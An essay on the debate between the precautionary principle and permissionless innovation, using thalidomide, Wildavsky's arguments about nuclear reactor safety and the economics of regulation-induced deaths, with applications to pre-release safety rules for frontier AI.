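# Permissionless Innovation and the Case Against Precaution in AI Regulation

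## What the precautionary principle says and who opposed it

Permissionless innovation is the policy of allowing new technologies by default and dealing with harms after they appear. Its supporters offer it as the alternative to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a government may, or must, restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Supporters of the two approaches have argued since the 1970s, first over chemicals and nuclear power, then over genetically modified crops, cloning and the internet. They now disagree about whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) before a disaster or wait to see whether one happens.

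### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle came out of environmental policy. West German officials worked from a forerunner of it, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and the United Nations seems to have given it its first international recognition in 1982. By the time the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it, and the European Union had made it the basis of its environmental policy by treaty. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) put the number of definitions at twenty or more and judged them incompatible with one another. They range from weak to strong, and nearly everything in the later debate depends on which kind a writer has in mind.

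Governments accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a state facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The principle covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, and it rules out only that one reason for delay, so a government that declines to act because a measure is too expensive has not breached it.

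Strong versions of the principle are older than Rio. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, which Sunstein quotes, suggested that activities should not proceed when their possible ill effects are not fully understood. A widely publicised statement of the strong form followed in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The full statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the account by the organisers, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if cause and effect have not been fully established. It omits Rio's qualifiers "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". It also places the burden of proof on the proponent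 of the activity rather than the public, which SEHN explains as meaning that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

The Wingspread text places the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. In effect, the activity cannot start until the proponent has proved it harmless, though this requirement is not explicit in the text. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, drew that conclusion openly in 2002 testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, which Sunstein quotes. He wanted decisions to prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

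Critics of precaution mostly target its strong form. Sunstein regards the weak form as a truism that no reasonable person could reject, but he concedes that it is still useful, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a poll of the late 1990s opposed any costly step on global warming until its seriousness was certain. Much official precaution is of the weaker kind, which matters for a fair debate. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, for example, call for proportionate measures and for examining the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Europe is also not always more cautious than the United States. When Sunstein was writing, Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

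### Thalidomide under the two rules

The history of thalidomide shows how much the results of the two forms can differ. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it soon became a remedy for morning sickness. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that the country had no effective drug law and that patients could buy thalidomide over the counter. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, traces what followed. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Reports of nerve damage in patients and of severe birth defects came early, but those concerned at first missed or denied the link between the defects and the drug. In 1961 two doctors working independently, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, identified thalidomide as the cause, and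 by 1962 it was off the market in most of the world. By then, more than 10,000 children had been born with malformations.

The weak form would have given a regulator little basis for acting in 1957, because nobody had yet pointed to a serious threat. Later, a regulator could have acted on the nerve damage, and certainly on the two doctors' findings, without waiting to learn how the drug worked, which Vargesson still called unclear in 2015. Under the strong form, the drug would not have gone on sale in 1957, because Grünenthal would first have had to show that it was safe, including in pregnancy.

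The United States came close to running that second experiment. American law required manufacturers to supply evidence of safety before sale, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused the application because the evidence was inadequate. She faced constant pressure from the company, as FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* relates. Reports of nerve damage and the possible effects in pregnancy troubled her. Even this law fell short of the strong form. A new drug could go on sale sixty days after filing if the agency raised no objection, so keeping this one off the market depended largely on an official who kept objecting. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and new drugs have since needed FDA approval before sale.

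Thalidomide makes the strong form of the precautionary principle look better than it is, so it should be generalised from with care. Requiring proof of safety only helps if the test can detect the harm. Mice, the usual laboratory animal of the day, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or primates, so a company might have "proved" the drug safe on them in good faith. Thalidomide is also remembered because it went wrong. A rule that holds back bad drugs also holds back good ones while their makers collect evidence, and the patients those drugs would have helped are not counted as casualties. Economists call this an opportunity cost, the benefit given up by choosing one course over another.

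Thalidomide turned out to have such a benefit. Doctors now use it for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the FDA approved the second use in 2006, as *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment* records. A permanent ban would have denied those patients the drug, but the strong form does not demand one. It demands a demonstration of safety, which for thalidomide would look roughly like prescribing it under a scheme that checks that no patient is pregnant.

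### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Kelsey was applying an ex ante rule, one that operates before an activity starts, such as a licence, an approval or a compulsory test. Ex post rules, such as liability in court and product recalls, operate after harm has happened. Most legal systems use both, and the dispute over precaution is about which kind they should rely on more. The governments at Rio committed themselves to both kinds, with environmental impact assessments of proposed projects in Principle 17 and laws on liability and compensation for victims in Principle 13.

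Ex post remedies worked poorly in the thalidomide case. No prosecution of Grünenthal or of any individual succeeded, the company did not apologize until 2012, and Vargesson found that survivors outside Germany had received little compensation from it, although some distributors did pay. The Wingspread participants worried more generally that victims have to prove that a particular product injured them, which is often hard, and that current methods of risk assessment give new products the benefit of the doubt. A defender of ex post rules can fairly reply that a firm which expects to pay for damage will take care beforehand, but a firm that doubts it will have to pay has less reason to do so.

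### Risk, uncertainty and the kinds of harm

Regulators who act before harm occurs face either risk or uncertainty, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, they can list the possible outcomes and assign them sound probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of one life, which an official can weigh against the cost of prevention. Sunstein himself thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to remove such a danger. Under uncertainty, regulators can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them, so they can't calculate an expected loss.

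Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that European policymakers invoke the precautionary principle only when they have identified a possible harm but do not know how likely it is. Some philosophers think decision-makers can estimate a probability even without good statistics. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses the best subjective estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, for example, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what people knew at the time.

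How bad an outcome could be matters as much as how likely it is. Bounded harm is limited enough that a society can absorb the loss, repair some of it and carry on. Catastrophic harm is so large that the society may be unable to absorb it. Existential harm is the extreme case, with no recovery. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not meet this definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

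A harm is irreversible if it cannot be undone at any acceptable cost, whatever its size. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way, and he considers two ways of giving the term a useful meaning. One ties it to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other ties it to the loss of things that are unique in kind.

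Thalidomide shows why the size of a harm and its reversibility must be considered separately. The damage to each affected child was permanent, but the harm to the countries concerned was bounded. They withdrew the drug, births of affected children fell away, and drug testing expanded to include several animal species. Much of the case against precaution depends on errors of this sort, which are terrible but which societies can survive and learn from.

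### Four critics of precaution

Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993), a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the earliest of the main critics. He argued against the American regulation of chemicals and nuclear power that developed in the 1970s, and in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he claimed that safety comes from trial and error.

Cass Sunstein (born 1954), then a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticized the precautionary principle in European environmental law and the international declarations. In a 2003 article and his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing.

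Max More is a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities. In 2004, when several governments were considering or imposing limits on biotechnology, he proposed the proactionary principle, which would require those who want a restriction to justify it. It has had much less official success than the precautionary principle. Holbrook and Briggle could find no official policy that cited it as of 2013.

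Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014 while at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He argued against regulating the internet and the technologies built on it, and preferred remedying harms after they occurred to requiring developers to get permission first.

### Two objections to AI safety rules

None of the four first worked out his position with AI in view, but their arguments transfer easily to it. Suppose that a government requires every developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to pass a safety test before release. One critic replies that the danger is not real: the systems cannot do what the regulators fear, or will not. Another grants that the danger may be real and replies that preventing it costs more than it is worth. People often run these two objections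 together, and a simple calculation helps to pull them apart. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster without the rule, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that chance which the rule removes, and *C* everything the rule costs, including opportunity costs and any new dangers it creates. The rule is worth having when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

The first critic puts *p* close to zero. The second can accept the regulators' estimate of *p* and argue that *C* is larger than they admit, or *r* smaller. Settling the first objection requires studying AI systems, while settling the second requires studying how safety rules in medicine, energy and other fields affect the people who live under them. A critic who is wrong about *p* may still be right about *C* or *r*. Wildavsky, Sunstein, More and Thierer provide arguments for the second objection, which is the subject of what follows.

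The calculation is easiest to trust when the loss *L* has a ceiling and experience gives some idea of the probability *p*. Bostrom denies that existential risks meet these conditions. He writes that they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so it is unworkable to watch what happens, limit the damage and adjust afterwards. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that he treats risk only as a threat, not as an opportunity, and that a disaster that killed a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than one that killed everybody. The essay may well be right about the odds, but this does little to help defenders of ex post rules, since no court could compensate for even the smaller disaster.

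Some arguments against precaution depend on errors being survivable. Trial and error requires survivors who can learn from the mistake, and liability requires a working court and a defendant who can pay. If the whole case against precaution rests on such conditions, it may be sound for most technologies but fail for the AI disasters that the strictest safety rules are meant to prevent. However, the objection that precautions have costs and dangers of their own does not obviously depend on anyone surviving the mistake. If that objection also holds for the worst harms, the size of the possible disaster is not enough to answer it.

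## Wildavsky's case that safety comes from trial and error

Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by making mistakes and learning from them. He also argued that precautions can themselves cause harm, a separate claim that is easily confused with the first. He gave the full argument in *Searching for Safety* in 1988, but much of it was already in a letter he wrote in 1979, a few days after a nuclear accident.

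### The letter after Three Mile Island

In late March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. The accident seemed to refute Wildavsky's recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, Wildavsky (1979) replied that it did not. He titled the letter *Trial Without Error*, his name for what he took to be his critics' demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error.

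Wildavsky's main reply was that people learn from their mistakes. Scientists make progress by rejecting hypotheses, and voters exercise control mainly by removing officials who have failed. He argued that engineers make machines safer in much the same way. The first models of a new machine are rarely reliable, and early users suffer from the defects, but their experience reveals the faults and the next generation gets a better machine. If a government blocks the first models, engineers can't learn from them. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for proof of safety. Such proof would be hard for a company to provide, because it would have to rule out one hypothetical accident after another, at great expense and with no obvious place to stop.

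Wildavsky also objected to finishing a risk assessment by leaning towards caution. The assessor has already weighed the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, so leaning further counts the severity twice. In a later radio interview, Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky*, he said that engineers used to estimate the load on a bridge and multiply it once, by ten or a hundred, whereas regulators now added a margin at every step of a long calculation and no longer knew what the final figure meant. Doubling an estimate at each of ten steps, for example, multiplies it by 1,024. The objection is good where the probabilities are sound, but weaker under uncertainty, where adding a safety margin is one way for assessors to acknowledge what they don't know.

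Despite the polemical title, Wildavsky wanted a balance between prevention and response. He conceded that a society which prevented nothing would overload its ability to respond. He wanted it to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" harms and to deal with the others as they arose.

### From uncertainty to the rule of sacrifice

The letter already uses the terms anticipation and resilience, which Wildavsky defined in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the 1988 book. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and he regarded it as control by a central mind. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. A government that forbids the sale of a drug is practicing anticipation. A drug industry that can invent medicines for diseases nobody foresaw gives a society resilience.

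Wildavsky's argument for relying mostly on resilience begins with the difficulty of prediction. To prevent a harm, a government has to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would stop it, as he and Adam Wildavsky wrote in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib. He doubted that governments often know these things. In the interview with Phillips, he said he had looked at important developments in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare and feminism, and found none that anybody had predicted. He argued that a government that tries to prevent every imagined evil will therefore waste resources on many false alarms and still be unprepared for a danger nobody imagined, such as AIDS.

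That is a harsh test of prediction, and it doesn't quite fit a regulator's work. Frances Kelsey only had to ask whether one drug might injure the people who took it, not foresee a social revolution, and she already had reports of nerve damage to go on. Such narrow predictions sometimes succeed, though they often fail too, as the insensitivity of mice to thalidomide shows.

Even a regulator who predicted well would face a second difficulty, which Wildavsky called the axiom of connectedness. James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) quotes him as saying that safety and harm "are intertwined in the same acts and objects". Chlorine makes drinking water safe from infection, but it also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Potato skins hold the vitamins and, Wildavsky supposed, the plant's natural poisons. A government cannot separate safe things from harmful ones and ban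 the harmful ones, because most things are both. He concluded that the test for a new product should be its net benefit, because a test of "no harm" would also exclude the safety that products provide.

If nobody can sort the good from the bad in advance, people have to find out by trying. Wildavsky preferred many people to try separately and quickly. Most of their attempts fail and disappear, but some achieve a better mix of risk and benefit, which everyone else can copy. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a friendly review in Reason, Walter Olson explained that this approach lets society see a danger before committing to a response. A central regulator, by contrast, makes one slow decision for everybody, and if that decision is wrong, there is no alternative to compare it with.

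Wildavsky added that people must sample the unknown "in small doses", and his argument depends heavily on that limit. People can learn from an error without great harm if it is small, somebody notices it, and others hear of it in time to change what they are doing. It is an open question whether AI failures would meet those conditions. Thalidomide met them poorly, because companies had sold it around the world before doctors traced the birth defects to it.

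Wildavsky extended the argument from single errors to whole systems. Under what he called the rule of sacrifice, the whole stays safe because its parts take risks, and a system that shields its parts from danger loses the ability to adapt. He opposed state rescues of large firms because he thought a market economy keeps its strength by letting weak firms fail. Other chapters cover how the human body fights disease and how plants and animals cope with danger. He thought a society that allowed risk-taking would also build up wealth, knowledge and organization, which would help it against dangers it had not foreseen, and he summed this up in the slogan "richer is safer".

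Wildavsky himself qualified the rule, saying that backups and competition protect a system only as long as the failure of one part is independent of the failure of its backups. Short called this caveat critical. He cited the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that large and complex systems with tightly linked parts are prone to accidents in which one failure sets off others.

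### When repair is cheaper than prevention

Suppose people in a country can imagine 100 dangers from new technology, and guarding against each one costs 1 unit. Guarding against all of them would cost 100. If only five turn out to be real, and repairing the damage from each costs 10, a country that waits and repairs spends 50, half as much. Guarding against only those five would have cost 5, but nobody knew in advance which they were.

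If one of the five instead causes a loss of 1,000 that nobody can repair, the country that waited pays 40 for the other four and 1,000 for this one, or 1,040 in all, while the country that guarded against everything still pays 100. This one exception reverses the result, even though ninety-five of the precautions were still a waste of money and the other four dangers were cheaper to repair than Wildavsky's opponents might have feared.

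The exception does not have to be that large, or certain. With the other four costing 40 to repair, a loss of 60 brings the two policies level, and anything above that favours prevention. Or suppose that the loss would be 1,000 but that the country doesn't know whether one of the five dangers is of this kind. If *q* is the chance that one is, the expected cost of waiting is

50 + 990*q*,

which reaches 100 when *q* is about 5 per cent. This treats the 1,000 as an ordinary cost that a country can average against others. A country that would not survive the loss has reason to switch to prevention at a lower chance than that.

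Prevention can also be partial. Suppose experts can't identify the irreparable danger but can narrow it down to 20 suspects. The country could guard against those 20 and repair whatever else goes wrong, for at most 20 + 40 = 60. This is better than guarding against everything or against nothing, and it remains better than full prevention until the list reaches 60 suspects. Wildavsky recommended something close to this in his letter, where he wanted precautions against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. In practice, the approach depends on how well anyone can draw up the list.

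The numbers are based on an assumption favorable to prevention, that every precaution works and harms nobody. Wildavsky rejected that assumption, and his best evidence came from nuclear power.

### How safety devices get in each other's way

Wildavsky wrote the book's nuclear chapter with Elizabeth Nichols, then a doctoral candidate in sociology at Berkeley. Their *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) gives a shorter version. They described how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had come to prescribe the parts of a plant in great detail, sometimes down to how many times a worker should turn a screw. The commission habitually added safety measures wherever it could. Nichols and Wildavsky argued that the benefits of these measures do not simply add up, because each new device affects the others.

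Earthquake protection was one of their main examples. Plants fasten their pipes to the reactor building with snubbers, devices that damp vibration. One NRC inspector told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". Snubbers protect the pipes from a rare event, but they also make the piping rigid. Rigid pipes suffer more stress in everyday operation, when the temperature changes by hundreds of degrees each time the reactor starts or stops. Snubbers can also fail, and workers have to remove them for inspection and may put them back out of line. In older and more cramped plants, the extra hardware gets in the way of maintenance, so jobs take longer and expose workers to more radiation.

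Precautions against hydrogen raised a similar problem. An overheating reactor can produce large amounts of the gas, which may burn or explode and damage its containment building. At a Vermont plant, the NRC staff wanted the utility to fill the building with an inert gas such as nitrogen whenever the reactor ran at 80 per cent power or more, since hydrogen can't burn without oxygen. The utility replied that anyone entering would then need breathing apparatus, and equipment in the hot, crowded space could snag the air lines. It argued that workers would therefore inspect the plant less, making a serious accident more likely.

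Tests and emergency shutdowns can wear out the equipment they are supposed to protect. A Florida company offered to start its emergency diesel generators briefly whenever the power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. The NRC staff decided not to require this because running the engines without a load might make them less reliable in a real emergency. An emergency shutdown puts the reactor through sudden changes in temperature and pressure, although it releases no radioactivity. One regulator compared frequent shutdowns to using a car's emergency brake at every stop.

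Inspectors could also check only a fraction of the work. One NRC section chief, who had been responsible for two construction sites with 7,500 workers between them, said he could not have looked at even 1 per cent of what they did. After Three Mile Island, the commission added many new requirements and moved staff away from routine inspections. Its representatives later admitted to Congress that it had completed only about 30 per cent of required inspections. Nichols and Wildavsky thought this shift of staff might partly explain a 1982 leak at the Indian Point plant in New York.

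This part of Wildavsky's case holds even if an accident would not be survivable. If a device makes a meltdown more likely, the reason to leave it out gets stronger as the potential meltdown gets larger. In the calculation *r* × *p* × *L* > *C*, such a device has a negative *r*, so the inequality fails however large *L* is. Anyone who proposes a safety rule for a dangerous technology has to show that the rule reduces the danger, however great the danger is.

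The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Nichols and Wildavsky wrote that no one knew how safe the commission's approach had left the plants. They showed that safety measures can interfere with one another, but not that reactors would have been safer with fewer of them. They also said that adding devices is "not, of course, always unsafe", and they favoured combining less detailed specifications with general performance standards. A performance standard is still a rule that a regulator can impose before anything goes wrong, so they were proposing a better form of anticipation.

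Nichols and Wildavsky's most vivid case, the 1986 Chernobyl accident, is partly evidence against their argument. The reactor's operators were running a safety test to see whether the steam and the turbine's momentum could supply power during a blackout. The test contributed to an accident that killed at least 31 people, and Nichols and Wildavsky used it to show that testing increases exposure to risk. But by their own account, the operators had to defeat several automatic shutdown and emergency cooling systems before they could begin, which left them few means of controlling the reactor afterwards. The accident therefore shows the value of those safety devices as well as the danger of a bad test.

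The nuclear industry did learn from Three Mile Island, as Wildavsky had said it would. The accident came from several smaller failures and a misunderstanding by the operators, while regulators had been preparing for a large pipe break. Hydrogen burned inside the building but did not explode. The NRC then applied the lesson to plants that had yet to open, requiring them to withstand a burn at least that large. Anticipation and resilience are hard to separate in a case like this, because much of what a society learns from its accidents ends up as regulation.

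### Wildavsky's own exceptions

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that a society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He argued that anticipation is the better strategy only if people can predict the coming change and know what to do about it (pp. 121–123). If they can see a danger coming but have no reliable remedy, or have a remedy but can't tell when they will need it, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good and use up resources that would have improved health. In the interview with Phillips, he gave public health measures as an example of prevention he accepted. He said prevention requires knowing what will happen, how and when, and having a remedy that "isn't worse than the disease".

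Wildavsky made an earlier exception in the 1979 letter, where he wrote that if nuclear power had been likely to dominate the energy industry, "I would want to limit it". He wanted risks diversified so that a country could cope if any one source of energy failed in a way nobody had foreseen. Even solar power, which he was keen to develop, might prove vulnerable to a change in climate. But he thought there was little danger of nuclear power dominating, and he expected competition to drive it out if it proved costlier than the alternatives, or more dangerous at a similar cost.

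This is a concession to precaution, since a limit on nuclear power would be imposed before any accident had shown the need for it. But it would not require anyone to predict what the accident would be. The limit also follows from the rule of sacrifice, under which one part of a system can fail for the benefit of the whole. An energy source can't be sacrificed that way if the entire country depends on it. Wildavsky had the same worry about safety policy. He argued that heavy anticipation drives out small organizations and concentrates risk in large ones, which makes serious harm less likely but makes any unexpected event more likely to be catastrophic.

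Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described the exception most relevant to irreversible harm even earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They imagined a society whose institutions are so distrusted, or whose surroundings seem so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But they immediately added that the evils that might occur are potentially limitless, while those that actually appear are limited in number. A society can err by omission, letting an avoidable disaster overwhelm it, or by exhaustion, using up its resources on evils that never arrive.

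Wildavsky's exceptions of 1978 and 1988 conflict when a danger is both poorly understood and irrecoverable. The test in the 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, is whether people know enough to predict the danger. If they don't, they should rely on resilience. But by the reasoning of the 1978 article, they can't rely on resilience against such a danger, because society may be unable to recover. Critics of precaution who quote *Searching for Safety* against rules for extreme risks are using the 1988 test and leaving out the 1978 passage.

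Wildavsky discussed a case of this kind, genetic engineering, with Phillips. He said that even critics of releasing engineered organisms thought an accident unlikely, though they feared it might be a bad one. He replied that nobody had even caught a cold from the process and that the benefits would be immense, and he called it foolish to hold back. This may have been good judgement, but it is an argument that the chance of disaster is tiny. That argument depends on facts about the organisms, and a general preference for trial and error doesn't support it.

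### Short's objections

Short agreed with much of the book. He accepted that policymakers should weigh benefits as well as harms, and he thought biotechnology had already advanced too far for rigid controls to work. But he found the assumptions behind the book's conclusion that resilience is nearly always superior "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous".

Wildavsky observed that society keeps getting safer even though it keeps introducing new hazards, and he inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many of the supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered through research and closer monitoring. He argued that much of the improvement in health came from those discoveries, and that governments might never have paid for the monitoring if they had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted.

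Wildavsky has an answer to part of this. By his definition, finding a harm that is already happening and dealing with it is resilience, and knowledge is one of the general resources he wanted societies to accumulate. Learning from error also requires someone to look for the errors. His inference about history is harder to defend. Governments were inspecting, licensing and vaccinating during the same years that people became healthier, so he cannot credit trial and error with the whole improvement. A favourable average can also hide a bad exception, as the example of the 100 imagined dangers showed.

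Short also complained that Wildavsky valued experience with a technology and neglected theory. Short thought it arguable that predictions about risk were poor largely because basic science was missing, in which case the best investment in safety might be basic research. Wildavsky had discussed theory in the letter, writing that if experience is unsafe, "only theory is left". He distrusted theory because the evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have occurred.

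Short's argument is stronger here. A theory can add to the list of imaginable dangers, but a good one also removes some, and the shorter list made selective prevention cheap in the example above. Wildavsky's own exception supports this view, since it allows anticipation wherever people can predict a danger and know the remedy, and scientific progress makes such cases more common. His preference for resilience rested partly on a judgement about how little people knew in 1988. Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made a similar distinction in a review of *Searching for Safety* that was otherwise full of praise. He thought anticipation useful for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones.

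Wildavsky did least to answer the objection about fairness. The people who gain from a new technology may not be the ones it injures, and people whose lives are at stake will take little comfort from a benefit to society in general. Short noted that Wildavsky admitted, and even insisted, that he was counting total benefits and harms. In the letter, Wildavsky had raised the question of who bears the risk, but only to point out that expensive substitutes for nuclear power would hurt the poor. By 1988 he was complaining that nobody could bear the burdens of change "if everyone says 'Not me'". People who say this may have a point, since under the rule of sacrifice they are the parts put at risk for the safety of the whole.

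Compensation could meet some of this objection, but Wildavsky criticized American personal injury law. He argued that courts had replaced fault with strict liability and so turned a flexible remedy into another form of regulation. Katzman found this surprising in an advocate of resilience, because the chance of compensation may make people more willing to accept a new technology. Short added that the law had never been good at deterring companies from causing injuries that take years to appear, or at paying the victims properly.

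Slow injuries also raise doubts about whether those who make an error will let others learn from it. Short wrote that companies often put their short-term interests ahead of safety, that governments and unions were not much better, and that governments sometimes conceal information. Wildavsky relied on competition to spread lessons. Competition does this when customers can see which product failed, but it works less well when the seller knows about the failure and customers don't. In that case, compulsory reports or inspections would help trial and error work.

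Finally, Short thought that damage to the biosphere had built up over centuries of industrial development and might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery was impossible. Unlike a single disaster, this damage can come from many small contributions, each of which can look harmless when checked on its own. People get no warning from the early errors, and by the time they notice the total, it may be too late to repair. Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses gives no protection here, because the doses add up. His 1978 passage about difficulties from which a society could not recover is more useful, since it would favour acting before the threshold. But following it would require knowing roughly where the threshold lies, and nobody could safely find that out by trial and error.

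## How the cost of a safety rule can itself cost lives

Even a safety rule that works as intended costs money, and the people who end up paying have less to spend on keeping themselves alive. Wildavsky's slogan for this is "richer is safer." The harm spreads much further than the danger from a safety device that interferes with other equipment, which affects the people near it. If a rule is very expensive and protects few people, it may cause more deaths than it prevents.

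*Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1994) describes how the cost of regulation can lead to deaths. Individuals ultimately pay for regulation, even when a company pays first. Some of them then spend less on safety and health care. Others lose their jobs and suffer from the stress, or smoke and drink more. The added risk to each person is usually tiny, so nobody can identify the victims, and economists call their deaths statistical deaths. For example, if a rule raises the yearly risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 for a million people, about ten more of them will die each year.

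In his Econlib entry, Wildavsky illustrated the value of income with a comparison by Peter Huber. Huber wrote that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, earning 15 per cent more reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Death rates in the same entry help explain why. Manufacturing work killed about 3 in 100,000 workers a year, while 840 in 100,000 Americans of all ages died from all causes. A man of 45 is safer than that average, but his job still accounts for very little of his risk of dying. Extra income therefore has to reduce his other risks only slightly to match the benefit of a perfectly safe workplace. The comparison is of little use for judging jobs that are still dangerous, and it holds only if higher pay is the reason better-paid men live longer.

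### Lives saved minus lives lost

Wildavsky wanted every rule meant to reduce risk to pass a minimum test, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*: it must save more people than it kills. Let *S* be the number of lives a rule saves directly, *M* its cost in money, and *D* the loss of income that induces one death. Then

net lives saved = *S* − *M*/*D*.

The rule does more harm than good if its cost per life saved, *M*/*S*, is greater than *D*, which economists call the cutoff. An official can apply this test without putting a price on life, because it compares lives saved with lives lost. The test is also more lenient than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million in 2015, so a rule costing $50 million per life saved would fail the ordinary comparison, but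 it would pass Wildavsky's test if *D* were $100 million.

*D* is hard to determine. Keeney (1990) made the first formal estimate in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures*. He compared incomes and death rates across American census tracts, found that people in poorer places died at higher rates, and treated the difference as if low income had caused it. On that assumption, every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars, induced one death. In Reason's *Regulation* (1992), Keeney stressed that the figure rested on several assumptions and was "for illustrative purposes only".

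The economist Kip Viscusi took a different route, which does not start from death rates at all. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, reasoned from how people spend their money and arrived at

*D* = *V*/*m*.

Here *V* is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and *m* is the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. Suppose that share is 10 cents, and that $9.4 million of health spending saves one life. A loss of $94 million then cuts health spending by $9.4 million and leads to one death. Viscusi estimated that a loss of $50 million, in 1990 dollars, leads to one death.

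Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999), in *The Cost-Per-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, added the unhealthy habits they expected to accompany lower incomes, such as smoking and heavy drinking. This raised the estimated number of deaths per dollar lost and so lowered the cutoff, to $15 million, again in 1990 dollars.

The choice between these figures can determine whether a rule appears to save lives on balance. Suppose a rule costs $300 million a year in 1990 dollars and directly saves 12 lives, or one life for every $25 million. At the 1999 figure, it induces 300/15 = 20 deaths, a net loss of eight lives. At Viscusi's earlier figure, it induces 300/50 = 6 deaths, a net gain of six lives.

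Viscusi later returned to the higher kind of estimate in *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017), which left out unhealthy habits because the evidence on them conflicts. For example, low-paid Americans smoked more when a tax credit raised their income. With the Department of Transportation's $9.4 million and an *m* of about 8 to 12 cents per dollar, the paper puts the cutoff at $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars. Earlier American estimates based on the correlation between income and mortality are $8 million to $26 million in the same dollars. A later update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, gives $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019.

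These revisions weaken the case against ordinary safety rules, because a higher cutoff means that the same cost causes fewer deaths. In 2000, Hahn and colleagues estimated that most of the 24 federal regulations in their sample increased mortality, although the 24 together reduced it. When Broughel and Viscusi compared their new cutoff with nine air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), all nine fell below it on the average estimates, costing $200,000 to $24 million per life saved. They warned that the number of lives saved was very uncertain, and for each rule the 90 per cent range included zero.

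### Whether money makes people healthier

American officials first used this argument in 1992, when the White House budget office suspended its review of a workplace rule on air contaminants. The office suggested, from a rough calculation, that the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. Congress called two of the office's analysts to testify. The General Accounting Office, which investigated for a Senate committee, objected that a correlation between income and mortality does not show that losing income kills people.

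That objection was sound. People who fall ill often earn less and spend their savings on treatment, so some of the correlation runs from health to income. A 1999 study by J. P. Smith found that this explained a significant part of the correlation. Other things, such as education, may affect both income and health. Lutter and Morrall (1994) had used international data in *Health-Health Analysis* to support a cutoff of about $9 million to $12 million. When V. K. Smith and colleagues reworked those data and controlled for more differences between countries, the effect of income fell to a tenth of its former size and was no longer statistically significant. If the effect were a tenth as large, the cutoff would be about ten times as high.

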